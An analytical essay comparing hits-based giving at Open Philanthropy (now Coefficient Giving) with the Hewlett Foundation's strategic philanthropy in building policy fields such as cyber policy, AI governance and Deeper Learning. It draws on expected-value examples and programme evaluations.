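# Hits-Based Giving and Strategic Philanthropy as Ways to Fund a New Policy Field: The Case of AI Governance

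## The two approaches and the fields they funded

Funders who practise hits-based giving back many projects that will probably fail, because a few very large successes should outweigh the failures. Strategic philanthropy means setting clear goals, following an evidence-based plan to reach them and measuring progress to correct course. Two American funders have each tried to build expertise on a policy question that hardly anyone yet worked on. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded work on the risks of artificial intelligence since 2015. Part of that work is on AI governance, which covers the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a long-standing advocate of strategic philanthropy, funded work on cyber policy from 2014 to 2023. Cyber policy covers the security of computer networks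 and related questions such as encryption, surveillance and privacy.

### Foundations, programme officers and policy fields

A grantmaking foundation gives money to universities, charities and think tanks (research organisations that try to inform policy) and leaves most of the work to them. A programme officer looks for people worth funding in one subject, recommends grants and tracks their results. Eli Sugarman, for example, had been a consultant and a foreign affairs officer at the US State Department before he joined Hewlett. According to *Eli Sugarman*, a speaker biography from the security conference BSidesLV, he managed a cyber programme worth $130 million over ten years. Some grants are for a single project, while others give general support, which the grantee may spend as it sees fit. An anchor grant is a large grant to an institution that the funder expects to hold a new field together.

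A policy field consists of the people, organisations, shared knowledge and money that serve one area of public policy. Field building means paying to create or strengthen such a field, rather than to win a particular policy. Hewlett's staff studied cybersecurity for about a year before they asked their board for money, and Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer (2014), in *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*, concluded that it could hardly be called a field. Government officials spoke of "cybersecurity", engineers of "computer security" and others of "infosec", and the different terms sometimes hid different priorities. Most of the experts they interviewed could name only one or two people they could think a problem through with, and the experts usually named the same people.

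Cybersecurity had plenty of money. The US Defense Department was reportedly spending $23 billion on it between 2014 and 2019. But agencies paid for weapons and systems, companies paid to protect their own data, and the little that reached think tanks came mainly from companies. As Garcia and colleagues pointed out, corporate money tilted the research towards how government action affects industry and left the results open to a charge of bias. Nobody had much reason to pay for independent thinking about cybersecurity as a whole. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) offered a more general explanation and applied it to AI. It argued that companies at the frontier collect the rewards of more capable systems immediately, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people, so competition pushes firms to spend too little on safety.

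Foundations could fill the gap, but most hold back. Several told Hewlett's staff that cybersecurity was important but that its size and complexity daunted them. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) observed that few foundations will take financial risks where effects are uncertain and hard to measure. Four years after Hewlett began, Inside Philanthropy's headline *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* was still accurate. A new field has no record of success to attract funders, and its members can't build one without funding.

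### Where the money comes from

William Hewlett, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, set up the Hewlett Foundation with his family in 1966. The foundation had about $9.8 billion in assets at the end of 2018, according to Digital Watch's *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*. Paul Brest, a former dean of Stanford Law School, was its president from 2000 to 2012 and became the best-known advocate of strategic philanthropy. Brest and Harvey (2018) recalled in *Money Well Spent (2nd Edition) Forum* that the foundation was one of the few committed to the approach in the years before 2008.

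Open Philanthropy's main donors are alive and still closely involved. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, founded Good Ventures in 2011. Moskovitz and Tuna write in *Our Story* that they already knew they wanted to give away the vast majority of their wealth. They sought advice from GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures and GiveWell began a joint project called GiveWell Labs. The project took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became independent of GiveWell in 2017, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so Open Philanthropy's employees did its work for most of this time.

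Open Philanthropy had directed nearly $1 billion in grants by late 2019 and more than $4 billion by mid-2025, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion for 2025 alone. AI is one of more than a dozen causes, and global health receives a far larger commitment. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts the total commitment to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028.

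The two funders also made decisions differently. Hewlett's staff had to persuade a board to let them enter cyber policy. At Open Philanthropy in 2016, a grant needed the approval of two people, Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation at the time. Karnofsky thought this was an advantage, arguing that a compromise among many people with different views will probably be defensible but seldom extraordinary.

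### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky made the case for hits-based giving in 2016 with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A grant's expected value is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, so the risky grant's is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, the same as the safe grant's. A funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either, but would choose the risky grant if its chance of success rose to 11%.

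So the arithmetic alone does not favour risk. Karnofsky also claimed that the best opportunities in philanthropy tend to be long shots. He argued that foundations are free to back early and unpopular ideas because they need neither profits nor votes, and that venture capitalists already rely on a few large winners. He also cited past cases, including private funding for the contraceptive pill and for the conservative legal movement in the United States. Because he chose these cases for the size of their effects, they show that hits happen but not how many failures a funder must pay for to get one.

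A funder who makes ten of Karnofsky's risky grants, each with an independent 90% chance of failure, would prevent 5,000 deaths on average, but has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of being unlucky and preventing none. It takes 44 such grants to bring that chance below 1%. Hits-based giving therefore suits funders with enough money to make many independent grants. In a young policy field, grants are not fully independent, since one change of government can cause a dozen of them to fail.

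Karnofsky wrote that a funder using this approach studies the subject closely, finds outstanding people and gives them money with few conditions. It does not require strong evidence, a high probability of success or expert agreement before making a grant.

### Strategic philanthropy

As he was preparing to leave Hewlett, Brest defined strategic philanthropy as philanthropy in which donors seek clearly defined goals, donors and grantees pursue "evidence-based strategies" for reaching them, and both monitor progress so that they can correct course. He treated "strategic", "outcome-oriented" and "effective" as synonyms. Hewlett called its own version outcome-focused grantmaking or outcome-focused philanthropy.

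In *The Role of Evaluation in Strategic Philanthropy*, Holley and Carr (2014) describe how the Walton Family Foundation, where they worked, plans and evaluates its grants. Staff first write a theory of change, an account of how the activities they fund should lead to the goal. They then look for grantees who share that goal, and together they agree on performance measures. When results come in, staff compare them with the targets and use what they learn to revise the grants or the strategy.

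Hewlett had a theory of change for cyber policy too. It would fund independent research and bring together experts from government, industry and civil society. It expected this to build trust among them, improve the quality of debate, and in time create a field that could handle problems none of those groups could handle alone. Each step is plausible but hard to measure. Brest thought that new fields need an unusually active funder because they lack strong organisations that already share the funder's aims and that it could simply support.

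### Why the labels overlap

Hits-based giving and strategic philanthropy overlap. In *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents*, Brest asked donors to adopt an "expected return mindset", in which a potentially great benefit justifies great costs even when success is unlikely, a view consistent with Karnofsky's. Hewlett had a formula for expected return, which multiplies a grant's benefit by its chance of success and its share of the credit, then divides by cost. Both men also cited the Green Revolution, in which the Rockefeller Foundation and others paid for research that raised harvests in poor countries. Karnofsky counted it as a hit and Brest as a classic of outcome-oriented giving.

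Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, calculates a good deal. It compares causes by their importance, how little money they already attract and how much progress more money could buy. Where it can measure results, as in its work on lead poisoning, it estimates the impact of each dollar. Where it can't, as with the probability of a global catastrophe, it relies more on intermediate goals and on ranking grants by judgement. Its work on AI risk relies mostly on judgement.

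Hewlett's cyber programme fits its label even less well. It had five-year goals and a plan for outside evaluation, but no policy it wanted adopted. The foundation described itself as "explicitly agnostic as to specific policy outcomes", and its staff told the board in 2014 that they knew too little to promote any particular solution. This is a mild case of sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. The same staff called the programme "an uncertain bet". When public interest in cybersecurity jumped later that year, the foundation more than tripled the programme's funding. *Hewlett's Is Upping Its Bet on Cybersecurity* (2014), an Inside Philanthropy article, contrasted this "nimble opportunism" with Hewlett's reputation for rigidity.

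The remaining difference is mostly in what a funder requires to make a grant. A strategic funder wants a credible explanation of how the grant will lead to the goal, and signs along the way that the plan is working. A hits-based funder can do without both if the possible gain is large enough and it trusts the person who will spend the money.

### Chronology

The Hewlett Foundation launched its Cyber Initiative in the spring of 2014 with $20 million over five years. That November it added $45 million in three equal anchor grants to Stanford, the University of California at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hewlett described the combined $65 million as the largest commitment a private donor had made to cybersecurity. It renewed the initiative in 2017 and closed it, as it had long planned, at the end of 2023. By then it had put $163.6 million into the programme, including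 344 grants. Open Philanthropy began its AI work in 2015, seven years before the release of ChatGPT.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Hewlett turned to AI directly in July 2026, when it announced a five-year programme that aims to give $100 million for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). Sugarman is leading the programme during its start-up phase.

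### Cyber policy as a stand-in for AI governance

Hewlett's AI programme is too young to judge, so a comparison of the two funders has to rely on cyber policy. The two fields are comparable in several respects. In 2014 few people understood both the engineering and the politics of cybersecurity, and the government and companies that held most of the expertise had interests of their own. Open Philanthropy faced a similar shortage in AI. Coefficient Giving recalls that it was short of both talent and strategic clarity at first, and that it mainly funded training and early-stage research centres. Hewlett also came to focus on strong institutions, a supply of trained people, and ways of explaining the work to decision-makers and the public. The fields also share some institutions, such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which was one of Hewlett's anchor think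 tanks and also studies AI.

The two cases differ enough to limit what anyone can infer from comparing them. Criminals and foreign governments were already attacking networks in 2014, and large agencies already existed to respond, while the AI risks that most worried Open Philanthropy in 2015 lay in the future. Hewlett took no side on cyber policy, whereas Open Philanthropy came to AI because it worried about worst-case outcomes. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025, about as much as Hewlett gave in cyber grants over ten years.

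It is hard to tell how much either funder caused its field to grow. In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, Hewlett Foundation staff asked whether their grants had created interest in cyber policy or merely benefited from it, and concluded that they had done both. The same uncertainty applies to AI governance, which gained enormous public attention after ChatGPT. The evidence is also uneven. Hewlett paid outside consultants to evaluate its programme, though many of the people they interviewed were Hewlett's own staff and grantees, while the statement that Coefficient Giving "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving itself. And because Hewlett ran its cyber programme so loosely, a success there is only weak evidence for stricter forms of strategic philanthropy.

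### Four tests of durable capacity

Durable capacity means expertise and institutions that keep working when their first funder leaves or the political mood changes. Neither funder set a test for it that would fit both fields, so the comparison here uses four of its own:

1. Do the institutions survive after their first funder leaves?
2. Do they draw on a variety of funders?
3. Do the people stay in the field, or take what they know into government?
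4. Can the institutions take up new questions as the subject changes?

Survival is the simplest test, but an institution can survive on money that compromises it, so the variety of funders counts separately. A field with one dominant funder runs a greater risk of capture, in which it comes to serve the interests or views of its funders or of those it studies. The test about people allows for think tanks that train a generation of officials and then close, which would look like failures in a count of surviving institutions. The ability to take up new questions guards against premature narrowing, in which a field settles on a few questions or answers before anyone knows which ones matter.

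Hewlett left cyber policy at the end of 2023, so observers can already apply all four tests to that field, though only over a few years. Coefficient Giving is still the leading funder of much AI safety work and expects to give more, so observers cannot yet apply the survival test to AI governance.

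## Choosing what to aim for

Before judging individual grants, a funder has to decide what the money is for. It can aim at a particular policy, such as a law or a national standard. It can try to make one danger less likely, through whichever policies turn out to help. Or it can build a field and let the people in it choose the policies. Hewlett aimed at policy in its programme for American schools and at building a field in cyber policy. Open Philanthropy began funding AI work with a danger in mind, but paid largely for research and field building because it could not tell which policies would reduce the danger.

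### Planning back from an outcome

The Hewlett Foundation's *Outcome Focused Grantmaking* (2012) describes the foundation's usual ten-step method, with five steps for planning a strategy and five for carrying it out. The guide's running example is Deeper Learning, a programme that Hewlett began in 2010 to teach American students skills such as critical thinking and teamwork alongside academic subjects.

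Hewlett's board begins by choosing a broad area of work. It does not use cost-benefit analysis for this choice because the candidates have no common measure, so the foundation makes its largest decision before it calculates anything. Staff then narrow the area to goals that are specific, measurable and within the programme's means. In education, they considered everything from early childhood teaching to job training for adults, and asked where limited money could do the most good rather than which problem was biggest. Their estimates ranked Deeper Learning above universal pre-kindergarten and lifelong education.

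The next step is a logic model, a tree-shaped diagram. The goal is on the far right, and branches run left through intermediate results to the activities Hewlett might fund. The theory of change gives the reasons for expecting each branch to lead to the next. For Deeper Learning, staff reasoned that schools would change if state and federal policy supported the change, good teaching practices spread, a network of model schools proved the benefits, and colleges helped set standards.

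Staff then do a capacity scan to check whether the organisations the strategy needs exist and can do the work. They look at the field as a whole and at the leadership, finances and outside relationships of its main organisations. If they find a gap, they can pay to fill it or choose a more modest goal. Hewlett added this step after it had planned Deeper Learning. In this method a field is a means to an end, so staff need a strategy before they can estimate how much field building it requires.

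The fourth step is to choose a few measures of progress and set a target level and date for each. The targets for Deeper Learning were 15% of American students by 2017 and 80% by 2025. Staff calculated that to reach them, five to ten states would have to change their policies, and 100 community colleges and school systems would have to serve as examples. The last planning step is to rank possible activities by expected return.

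### How the Deeper Learning targets fared

The Hewlett Foundation did not describe its targets consistently. Its *Education Program Strategic Plan* (2010) aimed for 15% of students to take tests that emphasised deeper learning by 2017, and for 80% to be able to benefit from teaching that emphasised it by 2025. The 2012 guide described both targets in terms of students "engaged in" deeper learning. The difference matters because students can take a test on skills that nobody has taught them. Hewlett tracked the tests, and Yuan and Le (2012), in *Estimating the Percentage of Students Who Were Tested on Cognitively Demanding Items*, calculated a baseline from the state tests then in use.

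The big opportunity came from outside the foundation. State leaders had drawn up the Common Core State Standards, a shared set of expectations for English and mathematics, and the federal government was spending $350 million on designing new tests. By March 2012, 45 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the standards, and all had joined at least one of two groups of states developing tests. Hewlett backed the standards heavily and gave both groups early, flexible funding. From 2010 to 2015 it spent more than $100 million on Deeper Learning as a whole.

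Hewlett later commissioned an evaluation from the research institute RTI International. *Charting the Progress of the Hewlett Foundation's Deeper Learning Strategy* (Warkentien, Charles and colleagues, 2017) found that the foundation had reached the 15% target two years early. At the start of the 2015–16 school year, more than 43% of the students who took state tests were in states that used one of the two new tests. That was about 9.9 million students, or roughly a fifth of all American public school students, so Hewlett passed 15% by either measure.

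However, a student counted towards the target as soon as their state used one of the tests. Herman, La Torre Matrundola and Wang (2015) found in *On the road to assessing deeper learning* that only 10–20% of the questions and tasks in the two tests seemed to require higher-level thinking, though these carried about 30–45% of the marks. They still expected the tests to be more demanding than the ones they replaced. But neither test properly measured teamwork, spoken communication, self-directed study or attitudes to learning, which made up much of what Hewlett meant by deeper learning.

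Hewlett assumed that better tests would lead to better teaching. In a national survey in 2016, between 41% and 52% of teachers said they were emphasising various deeper learning skills more than in the previous year. Warkentien and colleagues thought such trends fitted Hewlett's assumption but called the evidence for a causal link "thin". David Silver, one of the evaluators, suggested in the Hewlett Foundation's *Deeper learning, six years later* that more work with teachers might reveal how changes in policy and testing reach the classroom.

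The evidence for the teaching itself is better. The American Institutes for Research compared 20 high schools in networks committed to deeper learning with 12 other high schools. Students at the network schools had higher test scores and were more likely to graduate on time and go to college. But Hewlett had picked those networks because they were already committed to this kind of teaching, so their results are weak evidence that a new state test can produce such teaching elsewhere.

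Supporting the Common Core also made Hewlett's programme depend on how one policy fared. Of the 45 states that had joined the test groups by 2012, only 23 were giving either test in 2015–16. A Hewlett programme officer described the foundation's role as "promoting and preserving" the standards, which suggests that it had to spend some of its effort defending them. But Hewlett met its first target early, and it could hardly have met it at all without the Common Core.

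The 80% goal is harder to assess. The evaluation covered the period only through 2015, and by then Hewlett had reworded the goal again, to mean students in classrooms where the teaching emphasised deeper learning, which no state test can measure. In 2018, eight years after setting the goal, Hewlett was still looking for a way to reach most students. *Deeper Learning and Diffusion of Scaled Impact Evaluation Report and Executive Summary* (Caspary and Warner, 2023) describes how Hewlett began funding ten partnerships between researchers and schools that year to learn how such changes could spread through public school systems.

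Hewlett's Deeper Learning programme helped to create a field. Education First's *Building a Field, Grant by Grant* counts 107 grantees and more than 700 reports, tools, events and other products, and describes a coalition where in 2010 there had been only scattered interests. Education First is a consultancy that worked on the programme, so its enthusiasm is unsurprising, but it also acknowledged that schools were still struggling with what deeper learning meant in practice.

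### Why Hewlett chose a field for cyber policy

When Hewlett's staff proposed the cyber programme in 2014, they offered no equivalent of the 15% target, because they did not yet know which policies to favour. Privacy and security often conflict, and Garcia and colleagues told the board that it was too soon to take a firm position on the right balance between them, or even on how to decide it. Several experts had also warned them that defence officials were applying ideas from nuclear strategy to cybersecurity without thinking about the differences. One compared the field with nuclear security before Thomas Schelling and others worked out a general theory of deterrence. A foundation that picked a policy at that stage might have promoted one based on a bad analogy.

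So staff proposed four goals for the first five years, all of them about the field:

- a network of experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks;
- frameworks for thinking about questions such as who should govern the internet;
- more funders and more money;
- research to fill the most serious gaps in what policymakers knew.

Their expectations were modest. They hoped that after five years they would see the "beginnings" of a network and "early signs" of a framework, and that government and industry would have started to fund some of the organisations Hewlett had supported.

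Larry Kramer, the Hewlett Foundation's president, gave a second reason later that year. Hewlett wanted a "marketplace of ideas" in which experts would argue for competing policies, but the field was so undeveloped that no funder had an adequate place to begin. Under the 2012 method, staff would have discovered this in the capacity scan, after they had chosen a goal. In cyber policy, Hewlett made building that capacity its goal, and it kept to field-building goals when it renewed the programme in 2017.

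### Open Philanthropy and sign uncertainty

Open Philanthropy, unlike Hewlett, had a firm view of what it wanted to prevent. It was concerned about "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10% chance that such software would arrive within 20 years. Luke Muehlhauser, its programme director for AI governance, explained what this meant for its grants in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020).

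Muehlhauser began with a success from another field. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on preventing their spread. Ash Carter and others wrote the task force's report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid for former Soviet states to dismantle and secure their weapons. The programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

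The foundations cannot take all the credit, since Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when they met Carter. Muehlhauser used the case only to illustrate how much good technology governance can do, and did not suggest that AI resembled loose nuclear weapons. The case also differs from AI governance in that almost nobody in 1991 doubted that securing the warheads would be good, and some experts already knew how to do it.

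In AI, Muehlhauser could not be sure whether a given change would help or do harm. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster development might bring economic growth that makes politics less zero-sum, or it might leave less time to make the technology safe. This sign uncertainty differs from the ordinary risk that a grant will achieve nothing, because the grant could make things worse.

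He showed its effect with an example. Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If another $1 million grant has the same chance of producing 100 units of benefit, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, so each unit costs $50,000.

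Muehlhauser's second grant is more likely than the first to have some effect. A third case, which is not his, holds that likelihood constant to isolate the question of whether the effect is good or bad. The grant again has a 60% chance of doing nothing, but the remaining 40% is split between a 25% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 25 − 15 = 10 units, at a cost of $100,000 a unit.

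| $1 million grant | No effect | 100 units of benefit | 100 units of harm | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of harm | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Muehlhauser's harmful case | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| Same chance of an effect as the harmless grant | 60% | 25% | 15% | 10 units | $100,000 |

A funder that caps what it will pay per unit might accept the harmless grant and refuse the others. A grant with a 10% chance of success and no risk of harm is as good as the one in the bottom row. That is why Muehlhauser wrote that a hits-based funder can tolerate more grants that do nothing than grants that do damage.

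The bottom row also shows why a funder might pay for research first. Suppose the policy is either good or bad, nobody knows which, and the chance that it is good is 25 in 40, or 62.5%. If research could settle the question, the funder would make the grant only in the good case, when it is worth 40 units. On average that gives 0.625 × 40 = 25 units for $625,000 in grants, which is again $25,000 a unit before the cost of the research. A funder willing to pay $50,000 a unit could therefore spend up to $625,000 on the research. Real research on AI regulation will never give such a clean answer, so that figure is an upper bound.

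The probabilities are the weak point, because nobody can measure them. If the chances of benefit and harm in the bottom row should be swapped, the grant is worth −10 units. That would take an error of ten percentage points in each, which a funder could easily make on a question like this. The calculation is a good argument for caution about policies whose effects are disputed, but a funder cannot use it to identify which policies are safe to back.

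Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals (steps toward good outcomes from AI) because its expectations about their effects were still changing. It had nonetheless made 37 grants since 2015 at least partly for AI governance. Some paid for research into which goals would help, and others for scholarships, careers advice and expert advice to governments. It also backed a few goals that it had come to trust, such as better methods for checking that advanced AI systems will behave as intended. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that many of these grantees disagreed about both the risks and the remedies, which Open Philanthropy considered an advantage.

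Field building also carries sign uncertainty. A programme that trains officials can't control which policies they later support, and some of those policies may do harm. Muehlhauser admitted that even the work he most admired typically carried some of this uncertainty. Building a field first gives a funder time to learn, along with people who may notice the funder's mistakes.

### Whether a field-building goal can fail

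A sceptic might say that "build the field" is so vague a goal that a foundation can't fail to meet it. If a foundation gives more than $160 million to universities and think tanks, some new centres, graduates and reports are bound to appear, and the foundation can call them a field. The Hewlett Foundation's closing statement on its cyber programme does little to answer this objection. The foundation was confident that it had been "indispensable" but conceded that this was harder to prove, which falls short of the verifiable measures that Holley and Carr want agreed in advance.

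Hewlett's original plan did allow for failure. Garcia and colleagues gave the board a list of questions for evaluators, including whether experts from different sectors had begun working together, whether policymakers were using the research, and whether other funders had joined. They named the assumptions that might prove false, including that government and industry wanted independent research, and proposed outside evaluations after two and five years. In a later study published by the Hewlett Foundation (2018), consultants mapped the connections between people and organisations in the field and examined how cyber policy was made in three cases, including the US response to Chinese commercial espionage. Hewlett regarded its network as the most important outcome and the hardest to achieve.

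Hewlett did fall short on at least one count. It had hoped to draw in other funders, yet four years later Inside Philanthropy still described it as the one big foundation working on cybersecurity. The three aims Hewlett listed after 2017 do not mention new funders, although Informing Change's *Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation Executive Summary* (2024) records that staff used several fundraising strategies to prepare grantees for the foundation's departure. So the objection still has some force. None of the 2014 questions had a threshold, and a funder that can revise its goals halfway through may never have to report that it missed them.

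Numerical targets are only a partial remedy. Deeper Learning had a numerical target and a deadline, and Hewlett met the target without strong evidence that teaching had changed. Exact targets can also discourage difficult work. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, whose criticism Holley and Carr discuss, argues that nonprofits avoid the hardest problems when they fear having to report failure and lose their funding. That would be a serious problem in a new field, where the hardest questions are often the ones nobody has tried to answer.

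Still, the 15% target was exact enough for outsiders to check its basis, and they found the gap between the tests and the teaching. A field builder can get some of the same benefit by choosing in advance a few measures that could show it is failing, such as the number of other large funders or the share of grantees that could survive without the foundation's money. The objection applies more strongly to Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser's 2020 post lists grants and useful work, but no result that would have counted as failure. Because a hits-based funder expects most grants to fail, it may take a long time to notice that a whole programme has failed.

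### Matching the goal to the state of the field

A policy goal makes sense when informed people broadly agree on which direction is better, capable organisations already exist and a decision is close. All three conditions held in 1991, so the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations could achieve a great deal with one report and one meeting. In Hewlett's work on American schools, a decision was close and capable organisations existed, but Hewlett was less certain that the policy would change teaching. Neither the funder working on cybersecurity in 2014 nor the one working on AI in 2020 trusted its own judgement about which policies to back.

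When people agree on a danger but not on how to avoid it, a funder can make avoiding it the goal and switch between policies as it learns more. Open Philanthropy did this in AI. This approach gives a clearer test of relevance than field building alone, but it draws attention away from other harms.

Building a field suits the earliest stage, when it is unclear for most policies whether they would do good or harm, and few people are equipped to work it out. Its main drawback is that it is slow. Hewlett's work on cyber policy took almost ten years, while Berger and Oehlsen write that AI safety has to build its expertise "on a deadline". If governments make the important decisions before the field has formed a view, the advice the funder paid for will arrive too late.

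Both funders have since become more specific about AI. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had organised its work around seeing what AI systems can do, guarding against the worst outcomes and training people. Berger and Oehlsen also named proposals they found valuable, including SB 53, a California bill requiring large AI developers to adopt certain safety practices. Open Philanthropy kept funding people who disagreed, including two groups whose studies gave conflicting evidence on whether language models make biological attacks easier. The Hewlett Foundation chose three priorities for its 2026 programme: protecting critical infrastructure, reducing the security risks of new technologies and supporting global rules for them. These are closer to dangers and policies than anything in its 2014 cyber plan, but none has a numerical target like Deeper Learning's 15%.

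## Estimating what a grant is worth

A funder that has settled on a goal still has to choose among more proposals than it can pay for. Hewlett developed a formula for ranking them. Open Philanthropy relied more on judgement, and Karnofsky argued that a funder who insists on strong evidence in advance will miss the grants that could do the most good. Both funders weigh how much good a grant could do against the chance that it will do any.

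### Hewlett's formula

Hewlett first tried the calculation in 2007, in a programme that spent more than $60 million a year on reducing global poverty, and explained it in *Making Every Dollar Count* (2008). The Hewlett Foundation's 2012 guide describes the formula in words, which amount to:

Expected return = (benefit × likelihood of success × contribution) ÷ cost

The benefit is what the activity would achieve if it succeeded completely, measured in a unit that suits the programme. For Deeper Learning, the unit was a month of learning progress by one student. Hewlett regarded the likelihood of success, expressed as a probability, as the main difference between its method and ordinary business cost-benefit analysis. The contribution is the share of the result that the foundation can credit to its grant, since other donors and governments usually pay for part of the work. The cost covers the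 grant and the staff time spent on it.

Hewlett usually didn't count spending by other funders or taxpayers as a cost, because a programme can only optimise its own budget. This can make advocacy look cheaper than it is. Hewlett's 2009 plan for conserving land in the American West called for about $125 million of its own money over five years and about $7 billion from governments. Under the usual rule, only the $125 million would count. The contribution term corrects for this only if staff give the foundation a suitably small share of the credit.

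*Calculated Impact*, by Brest, Harvey and Kelvin Low in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, works through a real example. Hewlett was considering spending about $30 million over eight years to reduce corruption in Nigeria by helping citizens monitor public budgets and services. Its staff estimated that the work, together with other funders' efforts, could double the incomes of about 8 million people living on less than $2 a day. They put the likelihood of success at 25% and Hewlett's contribution at 10%. Multiplying the three numbers gives 200,000 people, at a cost of $150 each. The average income in this group was $644 a year, and staff assumed the increase would last ten years. On those figures, each dollar would produce about $43 of extra income.

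Hewlett's contribution was the most doubtful number. The foundation would have supplied less than 5% of the money, but staff raised its share of the credit to 10% because they expected its leadership to be catalytic. That judgement doubled the expected return, and no later evaluation could easily have shown whether it was right. Brest and his co-authors conceded that the estimate had "deep uncertainties at almost every node". They contrasted it with estimates for the job-training programmes that the Robin Hood Foundation supports in New York, which are much firmer because they draw on records of past trainees.

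### Filling in the numbers

The Hewlett Foundation's *Doing good today and better tomorrow* (2009) gives the fullest account of how Hewlett's staff arrived at their numbers, in its discussion of the plan for the American West. Staff and their consultants, Redstone Strategy Group, divided 1.5 billion acres into 12,000 parcels. They scored the ecological condition of each parcel according to who owned it and what people did there, such as mining or drilling for oil. They could then measure very different strategies by how much each would improve the condition of the land.

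The estimates also drew on two rounds of expert advice. Specialists first filled in surveys on the benefits, likelihood of success and cost of strategies they knew well. Then a different group, whose members knew the whole region, discussed the results and ranked the strategies. Hewlett used separate groups because few people knew both a single issue in depth and the full range of alternatives. The experts thought fuel standards and energy efficiency were important, but moved them down the list because national climate campaigns had already taken them up.

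Policy changes were harder to estimate than land purchases. For stricter oil and gas rules in Utah, staff used maps to work out how much land the rules would affect and how much they would reduce the damage. To judge whether such policies could pass, they consulted scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, and asked experts how much support to expect in particular counties and congressional districts. They based cost estimates on the budgets and staffing plans of organisations seeking similar changes.

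Choosing the strategies with the highest returns would still have produced a bad plan. Land in California's Central Valley ranked low because it is expensive to protect, but some ecosystems exist only in places like that. Staff therefore used a computer model to find the cheapest combination of strategies that met all their conservation goals. When they changed their assumptions about climate change and the damage from human activity, the core strategies stayed much the same. This kind of test can show that a ranking depends on a particular assumption, but only if staff think to vary that assumption.

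The Hewlett Foundation acknowledged the method's weaknesses. Data were often poor, and the models required an understanding of social change that even the best research universities often lacked. Some choices depended on values, such as whether the population programme should give priority to preventing teenage pregnancies or teenage births. Early versions of the calculation also greatly simplified how one investment could affect the value of another. Hewlett warned its staff not to choose activities merely because they could quantify them.

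It also suggested that a foundation building a field might let grantees take the lead, particularly in a new field where nobody yet knows the best strategies. Hewlett followed that advice in cyber policy five years later. The Western plan worked as well as it did because staff had detailed maps, a long record of conservation campaigns and an agreed idea of what healthy land looks like. A funder in cyber policy in 2014, or in AI governance in 2015, had nothing equivalent.

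### What became of the formula

In 2012 Hewlett called expected return estimates "the heart" of its method, and its education choices closely followed them. Staff rejected investments in community college data systems and teacher assessment because the estimated returns were low. The highest estimate went to a campaign to make deeper learning a national goal when Congress next revised the main federal schools law, which Hewlett expected to happen in 2017. Even so, Hewlett divided its money between that campaign and four other activities, including a reserve for opportunities it had not foreseen.

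Brest later admitted that in the early years the foundation had sometimes given numerical estimates too much weight, until programme officers objected to figures that contradicted their experience. By 2015 he was describing expected return as a way of thinking, not a calculation that every funder had to make. He observed that issues such as global warming are poorly suited to numerical estimates of benefits and probabilities. Hewlett's performing arts programme still made the estimates then, but considered them alongside site visits and reviews of grantees' finances.

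The foundation's leaders had changed by then. Parker's *The Shaping of Evaluation at the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* traces a greater use of evaluation to the arrival of Larry Kramer as president in 2012 and of Fay Twersky, who became head of the foundation's Effective Philanthropy Group. Twersky told Caroline Hartnell of *Alliance* magazine that some advocates of strategic philanthropy had run "the risk of too much certainty". She said a funder that locks down its theory of change can't adapt to new information.

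In 2016 Hewlett issued a new guide called outcome-focused philanthropy. *How we practice effective philanthropy* describes it as covering every phase of a strategy, from origin to exit, with an emphasis on "learning and adaptation". The description does not mention expected return, and the other guides on the same list deal with evaluation, progress tracking and listening to the people the foundation wants to help. This suggests that Hewlett had relaxed the expected-return calculation and no longer presented it as the centre of its method, though a short description can't show that it dropped the calculation altogether.

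The Hewlett Foundation kept the broader approach. Its *Evaluation Principles and Practices* (2019) makes evaluation an explicit part of each strategy's life cycle, and in its *Philanthropy Program*, staff describe a later review of their grants as "rooted in" outcome-focused philanthropy.

### Karnofsky's case for long shots

Karnofsky gave three reasons for expecting the best grants to be long shots. The first was his belief that a few past grants had done enough good to make up for many failures.

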